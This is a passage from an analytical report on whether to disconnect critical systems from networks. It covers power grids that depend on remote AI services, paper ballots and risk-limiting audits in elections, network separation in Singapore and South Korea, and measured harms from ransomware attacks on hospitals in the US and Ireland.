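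There seems to be no public account of an operator testing isolation for weeks, let alone three months. The Australian agency says it drew on a three-year program that gave it a direct view of many operators' control systems. That is good evidence of how those systems are connected, but not of how long they can run in isolation. Ukraine's power companies worked partly by hand for more than two months after the 2015 attack, but they were improvising rather than testing a plan for complete isolation. The three-month target is therefore a planning goal that nobody has publicly shown to be achievable. Operators have some reason to keep test results private, because a list of what failed would help an attacker. But the agencies could publish how long the tests lasted and which kinds of service failed first without naming the operators.

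### Remote AI services as a new dependency

Meanwhile, operators are adding new connections as they adopt AI. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares the spread of AI in infrastructure to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, they write, but its data centers depend on the grid for electricity and also need water and communications.

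If the fictitious transmission company used a remote AI model to forecast demand and spot failing equipment, it would lose the model at stage three. At first it could manage, because the people who used to make the forecasts could do so again. But Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which leaves fewer people able to step in. Once the forecasters had left, the company could still cut the link, but it would have no other way to do the work.

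The dependence of grid companies and data centers on each other could also slow recovery from a long blackout. Data centers have backup generators, but if these run out of fuel, a grid company that relies on a remote AI model to plan its restart would have to restore power without it.

An operator could avoid the link by running a model on its own computers inside the control network. The model would keep working in isolation, though without updates, and the operator would need the hardware and someone to maintain it. This would not solve the staffing problem, because the operator would still need people who could do the work if the model failed. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, warns that training for essential jobs could collapse if employers assume AI will soon replace those workers permanently.

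Defenders also want AI in control networks. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making resilience central to US policy on AI security and enabling AI-based defenses for control systems. If such a defense runs in the cloud, operators lose it at stage three, while an intruder's software may still be inside the plant. Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should deal with these dependencies now, because removing them later could be prohibitively expensive. Operators still choosing an AI service can ask whether it works offline, and can keep the staff who know how to work without it.

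## Voting: paper ballots and audits in place of trusted software

After intruders locked the controllers at a Polish heat plant, the staff wiped them and loaded saved copies of their programs. Election officials can't repair a damaged vote count that way, because the ballot is secret. A bank that records a payment wrongly can compare its records with the customer's, but an election office isn't allowed to know how anyone voted. If a machine stores the wrong choice, nobody can later find the voter and correct it. In 2004, a paperless voting machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost 4,438 votes. Officials could not recover them, and one statewide race that year had a margin of 2,287 votes.

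An election also has to convince people who wanted a different result, whereas a power company mainly needs its own engineers to believe that the breakers work.

Keeping voting machines off the internet does not ensure that their software can be trusted. Most are already offline, but before each election officials load the list of contests and candidates, usually from memory cards or flash drives. These could carry malware, as a flash drive apparently did at Natanz. A supplier or insider could also alter the software, and inspectors could easily miss the change. Appel and Stark (2020) expect 100 to 1,000 bugs in every million lines of voting-machine code. At that rate, an operating system of 50 million lines would have 5,000 to 50,000 bugs, and an attacker needs only one that is exploitable.

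Many election officials have therefore kept the computers for counting and brought back paper as a check on them.

### Software independence

Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Wack, a computer scientist at NIST, named this approach "software independence" in a draft for the advisers who write federal voting-machine guidelines (Rivest and Wack, 2006). A voting system is software independent if an undetected fault in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may still be wrong, but someone must be able to detect a wrong outcome without examining the code. *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any program in the system. If that attacker could change the winner without fear of discovery, the system depends on its software.

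A paperless touchscreen fails this test because its only record is the one its software wrote. Optical scanning of hand-marked paper ballots passes because people can recount the ballots. Rivest calls such a system strongly software independent, since officials can use the paper to correct the result. With a weakly software-independent system, they could detect an error but might have to rerun the election.

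Antrim County, Michigan, had an error of this kind in November 2020. Staff had not updated all the scanners after a late change to the ballot, and the first results showed Joe Biden winning the heavily Republican county. Officials corrected the totals within days. A full hand count in December differed from the corrected margin by 12 votes.

Rivest considered other ways to build trust in the machines and rejected them as substitutes. Officials can test some machines on election day, but malicious software might behave correctly until a voter gives it a secret signal that the election is real. Certifying the code shows at best that a machine runs the approved program, which may contain errors.

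Many polling places check in voters on electronic poll books. Rivest argued that these need a paper record too, because otherwise auditors must trust software for the number of people who voted. A printed voter list also serves as a backup if the poll books fail.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Paper is useful only if somebody looks at it. In many states, officials hand-count a fixed share of the ballots, such as 1 percent of precincts in California. This may be far more than they need after a landslide and too little after a close race. In a risk-limiting audit, the amount of checking depends on how strong the evidence is. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the main stages:

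1. Officials check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the election.
2. They write a manifest, which lists every box of ballots and how many it holds.
3. They set the risk limit, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will miss a wrong outcome.
4. They choose ballots at random, in a way that outsiders can verify.
5. People take out those ballots and read them by eye.
6. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise they examine more ballots, and may end up counting them all.

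Officials often choose the ballots at random by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public. Pennsylvania did this in 2022, according to *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026). Officials enter the 20 digits into a published formula that produces the list of ballots, so anyone with a computer can check the list. They must fix the order of the ballots before they roll the dice. Otherwise, someone who knew the numbers could order the ballots so that the audit checked only honest ones.

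A risk limit of 5 percent means that if the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which would reveal the error. The limit is not the probability that the reported winner is the wrong one.

The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, which works like an opinion poll of the ballots and needs no data from the machines beyond the reported result. Lindeman and Stark give an example in which the reported winner has 60 percent of the vote and the risk limit is 10 percent. Auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot that shows a vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each valid vote for anyone else, and stop when it passes 9.9. The running number measures how much better the reported result explains the sample than a tie would. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough, but if the candidate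 really has 60 percent, auditors should expect to examine about 120 ballots.

Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give an approximation for the average number of ballots n that such an audit has to examine:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

Here α is the risk limit, m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the vote, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a 5 percent limit, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so the numerator is about 6.

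- If the margin is 10 points, n ≈ 6 / 0.10² = 600 ballots.
- If the margin is 1 point, n ≈ 6 / 0.01² = 60,000 ballots.

When auditors check a random sample of ballots, a margin one-tenth as large requires a sample a hundred times as large. In a sample of n ballots, the winner should lead by about n × m, where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes, but chance typically moves that lead by about the square root of n. With a 10-point margin and 600 ballots, the expected lead is 60, well above the typical swing of about 24. With a 1-point margin, the expected lead in 600 ballots is only 6. Auditors need 60,000 ballots before the expected lead (600) is again about two and a half times the swing (245).

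The number of ballots cast barely affects the sample size, so a large state needs to sample about as many as a small one. In a small election with a narrow margin, the formula may give a sample of more ballots than were cast, and a full hand count is then simpler. The formula gives the average sample size needed, which is enough a bit more than half the time. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing two to four times as many ballots for a 90 percent chance of finishing the audit with the first sample.

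### When the sample does not confirm the result

A sample can fail to confirm the reported winner by chance, even when the count was correct. Officials can then draw more ballots, switch to a more efficient method, or go straight to a full hand count. If they switch methods, they have to adjust the statistics, because each extra test is another chance to approve a wrong result. The result of a full hand count replaces the reported one. A risk-limiting audit can change the winner only through a full hand count, so an unlucky sample may delay a correct result but cannot by itself overturn it.

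In a very close race, an audit can require such a large sample that officials may as well count every ballot. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the audit formula would have required a sample of nearly a million ballots. Georgia instead counted all five million by hand. The count confirmed the winner and uncovered several thousand ballots that county staff had never included in the totals.

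A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots than a ballot-polling audit. The scanner records how it read each ballot, and auditors check some of those records against the paper. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10 percent risk limit, auditors who find no errors can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the margin as a fraction. For a 1-point margin, that is 480 ballots, while a ballot-polling audit with the same risk limit would need about 46,000. But auditors have to find the exact piece of paper that matches each record, and many scanning systems can't keep records linked to ballots. Publishing a record of every ballot can also threaten secrecy, because an unusual combination of choices may identify a voter.

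Better statistical methods can also reduce the number of ballots auditors must draw. For Florida's 1.24-point margin in the 2016 presidential race, an audit would have required 96,608 draws with an established ballot-polling method and 46,563 with the newer method presented in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), according to that paper.

### The Netherlands and Germany

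By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used electronic machines, most of which were made by Nedap and kept no paper record. That October a campaign group showed on television that someone left alone with a Nedap machine for a few minutes could replace its software. The Dutch intelligence service found that another maker's machines gave off radio signals that could reveal a vote from a distance, and the government withdrew those machines before the November election. Unplugging a network cable would not have stopped the signals, because they came from the screen. In 2008 the government returned to paper ballots and red pencils.

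About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich challenged the machines' use in court, and in March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional. The court held that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without expert knowledge. It left the 2005 result in place because it had no evidence of machine errors or tampering.

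The ruling did not ban all voting machines, and one that also produces a record voters can check might be acceptable. But the German standard is in one way stricter than software independence, which is met if experts can detect an error. Risk-limiting audits might have trouble meeting the German standard, because most people can follow a hand count but would have to trust the audit's statistical formula. Germany can keep hand counting fairly easily, since each voter makes only two choices on a federal ballot.

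### The United States returns to paper

After the disputed Florida count in 2000, Congress passed a law in 2002 that gave states money to replace punch cards and lever machines, and many bought paperless touchscreens. In 2006, about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, showed no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Confusing ballot design is the most likely explanation, but investigators had no paper records to examine. The next year, Florida moved to get rid of most of its paperless machines.

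Other states followed more slowly. Around 2020, 12 percent of US voters still used machines without paper ballots, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the figure at 4 percent, with 69 percent of ballots marked by hand and 27 percent printed by ballot-marking devices after voters make their choices on a screen. Sherman (2026) found that only Louisiana's machines still had no paper record for voters to check. Louisiana officials have tried for years to replace them. The new system would cost about $100 million, including climate-controlled storage for the paper.

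The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that sets guidelines for voting machines, adopted a new version in 2021. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* explains that new systems must be software independent. They must also be unable to make wireless connections or connect to outside networks. An earlier draft would have banned wireless parts, but the final version lets manufacturers leave them in if they are disabled. Several computer scientists objected that someone might switch them back on. Australia's cyber agency objects to VLANs for the same reason, since changing a setting is easier than installing a missing part. The guidelines are voluntary unless a state adopts them, and states can keep using machines certified under older versions.

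All 50 states now check their counts in some way, but as of August 2026 only seven required risk-limiting audits, according to MIT Election Lab. Texas officials count 16 states that use them, presumably including those with pilots or optional audits.

Texas held its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind after the November 2026 elections. It included the US Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 points. For that margin, the formula shows that a ballot-polling audit with a 5 percent limit would check about 420 of the roughly ten million ballots on average. Critics wanted a full hand count, and one wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). That objection is mistaken, because rolling dice prevents anyone from choosing convenient ballots. The same critic also wanted officials to publish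 every record of who had handled the ballots, which is reasonable because the audit depends on those records.

Georgia went further and raised the number of contests it audits from two to 20, as WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. Auditors examined 1,050,204 ballots in less than a week, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). They needed so many because Georgia compares whole batches, not single ballots. After the state's smaller 2022 audit, in which staff counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, Stark (2023) calculated that a method he had designed would have needed about 1,300 cards.

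### Whether voters check what a machine prints

A risk-limiting audit compares the machine count with the paper. If a ballot-marking device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the paper is wrong too, and even a full hand count will confirm the mistake. Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters will notice for such a fault to be detected.

In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters notice errors on machine-printed ballots in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They set up a realistic polling place in public libraries, where 241 people voted on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printout. Without prompting, only 40 percent of participants looked over their printed ballots, and 6.6 percent reported the error to a poll worker. Signs telling people to check made little difference.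 Many more noticed the error when a poll worker asked them to review the printout, especially if the researchers had also given them a list of candidates to vote for.

Real voters may care more than people in a mock election, but the reporting rate would have to be much higher to be useful. Suppose 100,000 people vote on these machines and the true winner leads by 1,000 votes. An attacker has to switch just over 500 ballots to reverse the result. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters complain, officials hear from about 33 people.

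Officials would also struggle to know whether those people were right, because voters cannot prove what they touched. In October 2026, a voter in Nashville said that a touchscreen had recorded her choice wrongly three times. Tennessee officials found no evidence of deliberate switching and concluded that she had most likely touched the wrong part of the screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*). Their explanation is plausible, but a machine fault would at first look much the same.

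Older touchscreens with an attached printer have a similar weakness. The printout usually appears behind a plastic window, and the voter may never look at it, according to Verified Voting, a US group that tracks voting equipment.

Hand-marked ballots avoid the problem because no software comes between the voter and the paper, but voters can make errors on them, such as marking too faintly or circling a name. Georgia checked images of its ballots after a June 2026 runoff, and every error it found came from a hand-marked ballot, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). The state, which mainly uses ballot-marking devices, presented this result as support for them. The result is good evidence that scanners read printed ballots more reliably. But checking ballot images cannot show whether a printout matched the voter's choices,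 so it does not address the concern raised by the Michigan experiment.

Voting is probably safest when most people mark their ballots by hand, with devices available for those who need them. In March 2026, Georgia's Senate rejected a bill that would have moved the state to hand-marked ballots before November.

### Full hand counts compared with machines and audits

Some critics of voting machines want people to count every ballot by hand. Under this full de-digitization, computers would have no part in determining the result, and citizens could watch the whole process.

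But people make mistakes in long, repetitive counts. In a 2012 laboratory study, Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert found error rates of up to 2 percent, depending on the procedure. In *Learning from Recounts* (2018), Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues compared original counts in Wisconsin with later recounts and found that scanners were more accurate on average than people. Most human errors are accidental and partly cancel out, whereas malicious software would shift votes in one direction. Random errors of 1 or 2 percent can still leave the winner of a close race in doubt.

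Long ballots make hand counting much slower. Officials in Mohave County, Arizona, ran a trial in 2023 with 850 ballots, each containing 36 contests. A team of seven needed about three minutes per ballot and made 46 errors in 30,600 contests, or 0.15 percent. At that speed, one team would have needed 657 eight-hour days to count the 105,000 ballots expected in 2024. The county estimated the cost at more than $1.1 million and abandoned the plan to count by hand.

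Counting one or two contests is much easier. In Georgia's 2026 audits, the hand counts agreed with the machines on 99.98 percent of the votes checked, a difference of about 300 votes in 1.5 million. Teams may have recounted batches that didn't match at first, in which case their original error rate was higher. Still, the audits show that people can count accurately when the task is narrow and they have another count to compare with.

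A machine count followed by an audit is the better choice for most American elections. The machines produce totals on election night, and auditors then examine a few hundred ballots after a clear win or many thousands after a close one. A full hand count is reasonable where ballots are short, as in Germany and the Netherlands. Where ballots are long, a hand count costs more, takes longer and introduces its own errors, and officials would want an independent count to check it against.

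### Who looks after the ballots

People stole elections with paper ballots long before computers. In 1948 Lyndon Johnson won a Texas primary for the US Senate by 87 votes after officials in one town reported about 200 late additions, nearly all for him. In 1977 a local election judge, an insider who didn't need to break into anything, said he had certified votes he knew were fraudulent.

An audit alone cannot detect this kind of fraud, because auditors treat the paper ballots as correct. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the ballots are complete and unaltered, an audit "might be mere theater". The usual protections are numbered seals, locked storage, cameras, and staff from rival parties who move ballots together. Officials also compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest sampling ballots at the polling place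 on election night, before anyone has had time to tamper with them, although poll workers are tired by then.

Paper limits how much one insider can do. Changing thousands of ballots across many counties takes many people and a lot of handling, while a single altered program can affect every machine that runs it. In a race as close as Johnson's, though, tampering with one ballot box is enough to change the result.

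Insiders can interfere with the machines too. In 2021 Tina Peters, the elections clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, helped an outsider copy the hard drives of the county's voting equipment, and a jury convicted her in 2024. The copies could help an attacker look for flaws in the software. But Colorado votes on paper and has held statewide risk-limiting audits since 2017, so the accuracy of its results does not depend on keeping that software secret.

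### Voters with disabilities and voters abroad

A paper ballot is hard to use for someone who cannot see it or hold a pen. The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires each polling place to have equipment that lets people with disabilities vote privately and independently. Ballot-marking devices meet this requirement with audio, large type and special switches. Researchers at Rutgers University found that 11 percent of voters with disabilities reported some difficulty in voting in 2020, compared with 6 percent of other voters.

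A blind voter who uses a ballot-marking device may be unable to check the printout without a second machine to read it aloud. The second machine should come from a different supplier, or the same faulty software could print the wrong name and read out the right one. If only a few people in a precinct use the ballot-marking device, its printouts may stand out and reveal how they voted. Some polling places therefore encourage other voters to use it too, though this gives an attacker more ballots to alter.

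Since 2009, federal law has required states to offer military and overseas voters a blank ballot electronically, generally at least 45 days before a federal election. The voter can then print the ballot, mark it and mail it back, so the network carries only the blank form. Mail from a ship or a war zone can still arrive too late, so about thirty states let some of these voters return marked ballots by fax, email or a website. In a 2020 assessment, CISA and three other federal agencies rated electronic delivery of blank ballots as low risk and electronic return as high risk. An emailed ballot also reaches the election office with the sender's name attached, and many states ask these voters to waive their right to secrecy.

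In 2010, Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack its new internet voting system before using it in a real election. Within 48 hours, a University of Michigan team had taken control of the server, changed every vote and uncovered nearly every secret ballot. Officials did not notice for almost two business days, although the team had left an obvious clue. The city dropped its plans to accept votes through the system that year.

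In *Securing the Vote* (2018), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that no known technology could guarantee the secrecy, security and verifiability of a marked ballot sent over the internet, and recommended against returning ballots that way until one could. They also called for every US election to use human-readable paper ballots by 2020, and for states to require risk-limiting audits within ten years.

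Estonia is the main counterexample. It has offered internet voting nationally since 2005, and about half of its voters used it in the 2023 parliamentary election. A national digital identity system verifies voters' identities, and cryptographic checks let them confirm that the server received their choices. Voters can also replace an online vote with a later one, which gives them some protection against pressure from family or employers. No one has shown that an attacker changed an Estonian result. But online votes leave no paper ballots to recount. Anyone who doubts those votes has to rely on cryptography that few people can check, which the German court would not accept for a public election.

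## Offices and hospitals without networks: the measured costs

An election office can keep its counting machines offline because it uses them only a few days a year. Civil servants and hospital staff use networks all day, so disconnecting them disrupts more work, and the disruption should be easier to measure. Some of the evidence comes from governments that deliberately separated office computers from the internet. The rest comes from hospitals hit by ransomware, malware that locks an organization's files until it pays.

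The government evidence probably understates the disruption caused by disconnecting, because a government that has chosen separation has little reason to look for the unofficial ways its staff get around it. A hospital hit by ransomware loses its computers without warning, and often some of its data too, so its experience probably overstates the disruption that a rehearsed switch to paper would cause.

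### Singapore's office computers

In June 2016 Singapore's government confirmed that it would cut off internet access on public servants' work computers, which numbered about 100,000 according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore public servants computers to have no internet access next year* (2016). Trials had begun that April among staff of the Infocomm Development Authority, the agency in charge. GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government* reported that staff who needed the web could request a second device, but that this device could not reach the email system or citizens' data.

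Work computers could still exchange email with the outside world, so this was not an air gap. The measure mainly stopped civil servants from opening malicious links in emails and made it hard for malware that got in some other way to send files out over the web.

The IDA said the change would not disrupt government operations, according to Inquirer Technology's *Singapore blocking Internet access on government computers* (2016). But in *Secure Internet Surfing*, the government's technology agency, GovTech, later called the separation a "last-resort measure" that "impeded productivity". GovTech built the system that replaced it, so it benefits from describing the old arrangement as a burden, but officials rarely admit such a cost voluntarily.

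Singapore does not seem to have published how much working time was lost. The separation applied every working day, so if each of 100,000 people lost ten minutes a day to switching devices and retyping what they found, the loss would be 2 percent of their working time, or the work of about 2,000 people.

It was unclear from the start whether staff could forward work emails to personal accounts as a workaround. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that the Straits Times had said they could, while an IDA spokesperson told the BBC that they could forward only emails unrelated to work. Under the rule the Straits Times described, staff could have moved government documents onto private email services that the government did not control.

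Civil servants can now browse on their work devices again. The replacement opens each web page in an isolated container on another machine and filters out malware before anything reaches the user. A second tool checks downloaded files and passes on only clean content. Staff have to request access to sites not yet on an approved list. The protection now depends on software working correctly, whereas a separate laptop protected the work computer even if the laptop was infected. In exchange, staff can open links directly from emails and documents, a habit the original policy was meant to make harmless.

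### SingHealth and the public hospitals

Singapore's public hospitals had not yet separated their work computers from the internet when attackers broke into SingHealth, the country's largest group of public healthcare institutions. Between June 27 and July 4, 2018, the attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients and records of the medicines dispensed to about 160,000 of those patients, including the prime minister. They had been in the network since at least August 2017, when they infected an office computer with internet access.

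Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said the hospitals could and should have separated their computers from the internet, and that this would have disrupted the attack. He was probably right, because the attackers used the internet to control their malware and to take the data out. But a public inquiry also found that administrator passwords were weak, that nobody had fixed known flaws, and that staff noticed signs of the attack but did not report them in time. Better practice on any of these might have stopped the theft while leaving doctors online.

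The Health Ministry cut off web browsing at SingHealth on July 20, 2018, and at the other public hospital groups within days. It acknowledged that this delayed some services and gave staff more work. Doctors look up drug information and guidelines online, and hospital systems exchange data with outside agencies, so a rule written for government offices suited hospitals poorly. The ministry does not appear to have published figures on the delays, which makes them hard to compare with the effects of a ransomware attack.

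In January 2019, the inquiry advised hospitals to reconsider how they used the internet and to weigh full separation against browsers that run in isolation. The ministry then planned a trial of such a browser at one hospital group. Hospitals and government offices therefore began moving toward the same compromise, in which staff can view the web but their computers do not connect to it directly.

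### South Korea's separation rules

In March 2013, malware erased tens of thousands of computers at three South Korean broadcasters and several banks. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, then legally required financial companies to separate their internal networks from the internet. Data centers had to use physically separate equipment, while other offices could separate the networks with software. Government agencies had begun separating their own networks several years earlier.

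The 2013 malware spread partly through servers that the companies used to distribute software updates. Network separation would have helped only if it had kept the attackers away from those servers.

Two later breaches show how links survive between networks that are supposed to be separate. In 2016 intruders reached the South Korean military's internal network through a server that someone had mistakenly connected to both that network and the internet. The government identified the intruders as North Korean, and a lawmaker later said that the stolen files included war plans. In October 2025 the country's intelligence service disclosed that intruders had been using stolen credentials to enter the government's internal document system for nearly three years. They got in through the service that let officials work from home, an approved exception that made the separation tolerable for staff.

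The rules became more burdensome as software moved to the cloud. Most generative AI services run on the supplier's computers, so bank employees on internal networks could not use them. In August 2024 the commission published a plan to relax the rules in stages. It began granting companies temporary exemptions to use generative AI if they took extra security measures. The plan ends with a new law that would set security goals, let companies choose how to meet them, and hold them more responsible for failures.

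The intelligence service announced a similar change for government in 2024 and published the first full version of its guidelines in September 2025. Agencies now sort systems into classified, sensitive and open groups, each with different protections. Open systems can use outside services, including AI, while classified ones remain strictly separated. At the end of 2025, separation was still the default for financial companies, and those that wanted outside AI services generally had to apply for an exemption.

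Officials in both countries decided that separation had become more burdensome, but their retreat from it does not prove that it failed as a defense. They seem to have relied on judgment and complaints, because neither government published a before-and-after comparison of how much work its staff completed. They also lacked a good count of the attacks that separation had stopped. South Korea's new approach resembles Danzig's proposal to give up digital benefits only where a failure would do the most damage.

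### American hospitals in the week of an attack

Researchers have measured the harm from forced disconnection more carefully. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied American hospitals hit by ransomware, combining a database of attacks from 2016 through 2021 with insurance claims from Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version of the paper, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counted 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals.

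The researchers compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but in a different hospital market. They left out close neighbors because those hospitals take in diverted patients, which would have distorted the comparison. As a check, they also compared the attacked hospitals with ones that were attacked at least five weeks later. These later victims may resemble the first group more closely, since they too were attractive or careless enough to be attacked.

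The number of patients treated at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found that Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent in the first week, and that 26 percent fewer patients arrived at the emergency room by ambulance. Nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency patients.

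The effect on deaths was harder to measure because sicker patients stay longer, so those still in the hospital on the day of an attack are usually sicker than those who went home the week before. Neprash and colleagues describe in their appendix how they accounted for this by comparing attacked hospitals with others. At hospitals that were not under attack, the death rate among patients still in the hospital on the same date was 2.77 percentage points higher than among those discharged in the previous five weeks. At attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The difference of 1.18 points is the estimated effect of the attack. After adjusting for age, illness and type of treatment, the estimate was 1.27 points, or 1.40 with the second comparison group.

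An increase of 1.27 percentage points means about 13 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients already in the hospital when the attack began. The two estimates are increases of 34 and 38 percent over the usual death rate. The 1.27-point estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.9 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, which means the attacks very probably killed people.

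The estimated increase depends on which hospitals serve as the comparison. McGlave and colleagues had estimated an increase of only 0.77 points when they used a broader group of hospitals in the same state. They also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. One possible reason is that slow paperwork kept dying patients in the hospital longer, so some died there who would otherwise have died at home or in a hospice. The 30-day measure may also be too noisy to show the effect.

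These numbers come from attacks that gave staff no notice and cut off their access to records as well as networks, so they don't measure the effect of working offline alone. A hospital that disconnected on a chosen day could first print its patient lists, postpone routine surgery and bring in more nurses. But the study also averages over many attacks that caused little or no disruption, so the effects of a complete loss of computers are probably worse than the average. The attacked hospitals could also send patients to neighboring hospitals that were working normally, which would not be possible if a whole region disconnected at once.

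### Ireland shuts down its health network

Ireland came close to that situation in May 2021. The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with about 70,000 computers and other devices at some 4,000 locations. An employee had opened a malicious spreadsheet on March 18. The attackers explored the network for eight weeks, then began encrypting files at 1 a.m. on May 14. In response, the HSE switched off all its systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

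PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, found that the disconnection removed the attackers' access. It also cut every doctor off from HSE systems, including those the ransomware had not touched. The HSE disconnected in response to the attack, after most of the damage had been done. HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80 percent of the organization's systems. Hospitals and an antivirus supplier had sent warnings in the preceding days, but nobody at the HSE had started an investigation.

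Differences among the hospitals help separate the cost of disconnection from the cost of the attack. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, describes these differences. Some independently run hospitals still had working systems of their own, and their main problems came from the HSE's decision to disconnect the national ones. Others were much worse off because their own systems had been encrypted or because they relied on a clinical system that the HSE hosted. Hospital staff told PwC that the HSE had disconnected the national systems without considering how much the hospitals depended on them. The decision may still have been right, since nobody knew that night how far the attackers had gone, but a list of those dependencies would have let the HSE restore the most important services first.

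The HSE refused to pay the ransom of nearly $20 million, but the attackers released a decryption key on May 20. Even with the key, the HSE took until September 21 to recover all its servers. Without it, restoring from backups, which were mostly on disks and tapes, would have taken much longer, and PwC thought that a good deal of data would have been permanently lost.

The attack cost the HSE about €51 million in 2021, mostly for outside specialists, new equipment and extra hospital costs. The Comptroller and Auditor General noted that this leaves out the staff time spent keeping paper records and later typing them into the restored systems, which the HSE could not calculate. This staff time is the largest part of the cost of working offline. If, say, 65,000 employees (half the workforce) each lost an hour a day for 30 working days, at €30 an hour, the loss would be €58.5 million, more than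 all the costs the HSE recorded.

The auditor also could not separate appointments cancelled because of the attack from those cancelled because of Covid-19. Ireland therefore has a detailed account of what went wrong but no estimate of additional deaths to compare with the American one.

### What staff could do on paper

The attack hardly affected clinics and care homes that still used paper records. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, held group interviews with 36 Irish health workers. One described the effect on such services as "negligible", and another said that without computers, staff had more time to sit and talk with residents.

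Hospitals could use paper in place of a computer when the computer's main job was to carry a message. Runners took samples to the laboratory and brought back results. Staff tracked free beds on whiteboards, and radiologists printed X-rays on film. These methods were slower and led to mistakes. One surgeon asked where a patient was after that patient had already had the operation. Paper forms did not prompt staff for missing information, so some of it was never recorded.

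Paper was much less useful for retrieving existing records than for starting new ones, because hospitals could not print old records after their systems had gone down. Radiology departments could take new X-rays but could not compare them with old ones or send them to another hospital. Maternity staff had no patient histories. Some backup systems held basic data on patients from the previous one or two weeks, but the data soon went out of date.

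A few treatments had no manual version. Radiotherapy machines deliver doses according to a digital plan, and all five public centers stopped treating patients. Staff could not look up whom to call to cancel treatment. Clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose plans from memory, and private hospitals treated urgent cases. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that treatment took several days to resume. Afterward, staff worked weekends to make up for the gaps. One clinician told Moore and colleagues that they still woke at four in the morning "in a cold sweat about what we did".

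*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same division internationally. It lists 316 kinds of harm to patients, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Patients with strokes or major injuries suffered from delays of minutes or hours. Patients with cancer or diabetes suffered because their treatment depended on digital equipment or records. The posts also revealed problems that the studies had mostly missed, such as electronic doors that kept staff from reaching patients. Because the list is drawn from reports, some of them anonymous, it is a good guide to what a fallback plan should cover but cannot show how often each harm occurs.

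A hospital could prepare for a network outage by printing a short summary for each inpatient every day, keeping contact lists on paper, and arranging in advance for another center to take its radiotherapy patients. Some Irish staff now keep a paper copy of each chart. These measures take time every day and create more copies of private records to protect, but they would have addressed several of the worst problems of May 2021.

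### Staff who had never worked on paper

Many Irish hospital workers had never recorded patient information on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them during the crisis. Ransomware also disrupted an American trauma center for two months. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a survey found that trainee surgeons who were good with digital systems struggled with manual ones, so senior surgeons had to spend more effort teaching them. When a large English teaching hospital lost its electronic pathology system in 2016, junior doctors seemed to struggle without routine blood test results, while senior doctors were largely untroubled.

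The senior doctors may have coped because they had once worked without computers, or because they had more clinical judgment. Both probably helped, but only the first explanation means that the skill will disappear when they retire. A hospital that relies on its older staff to run the paper system should expect outages to become harder to manage as those staff leave.

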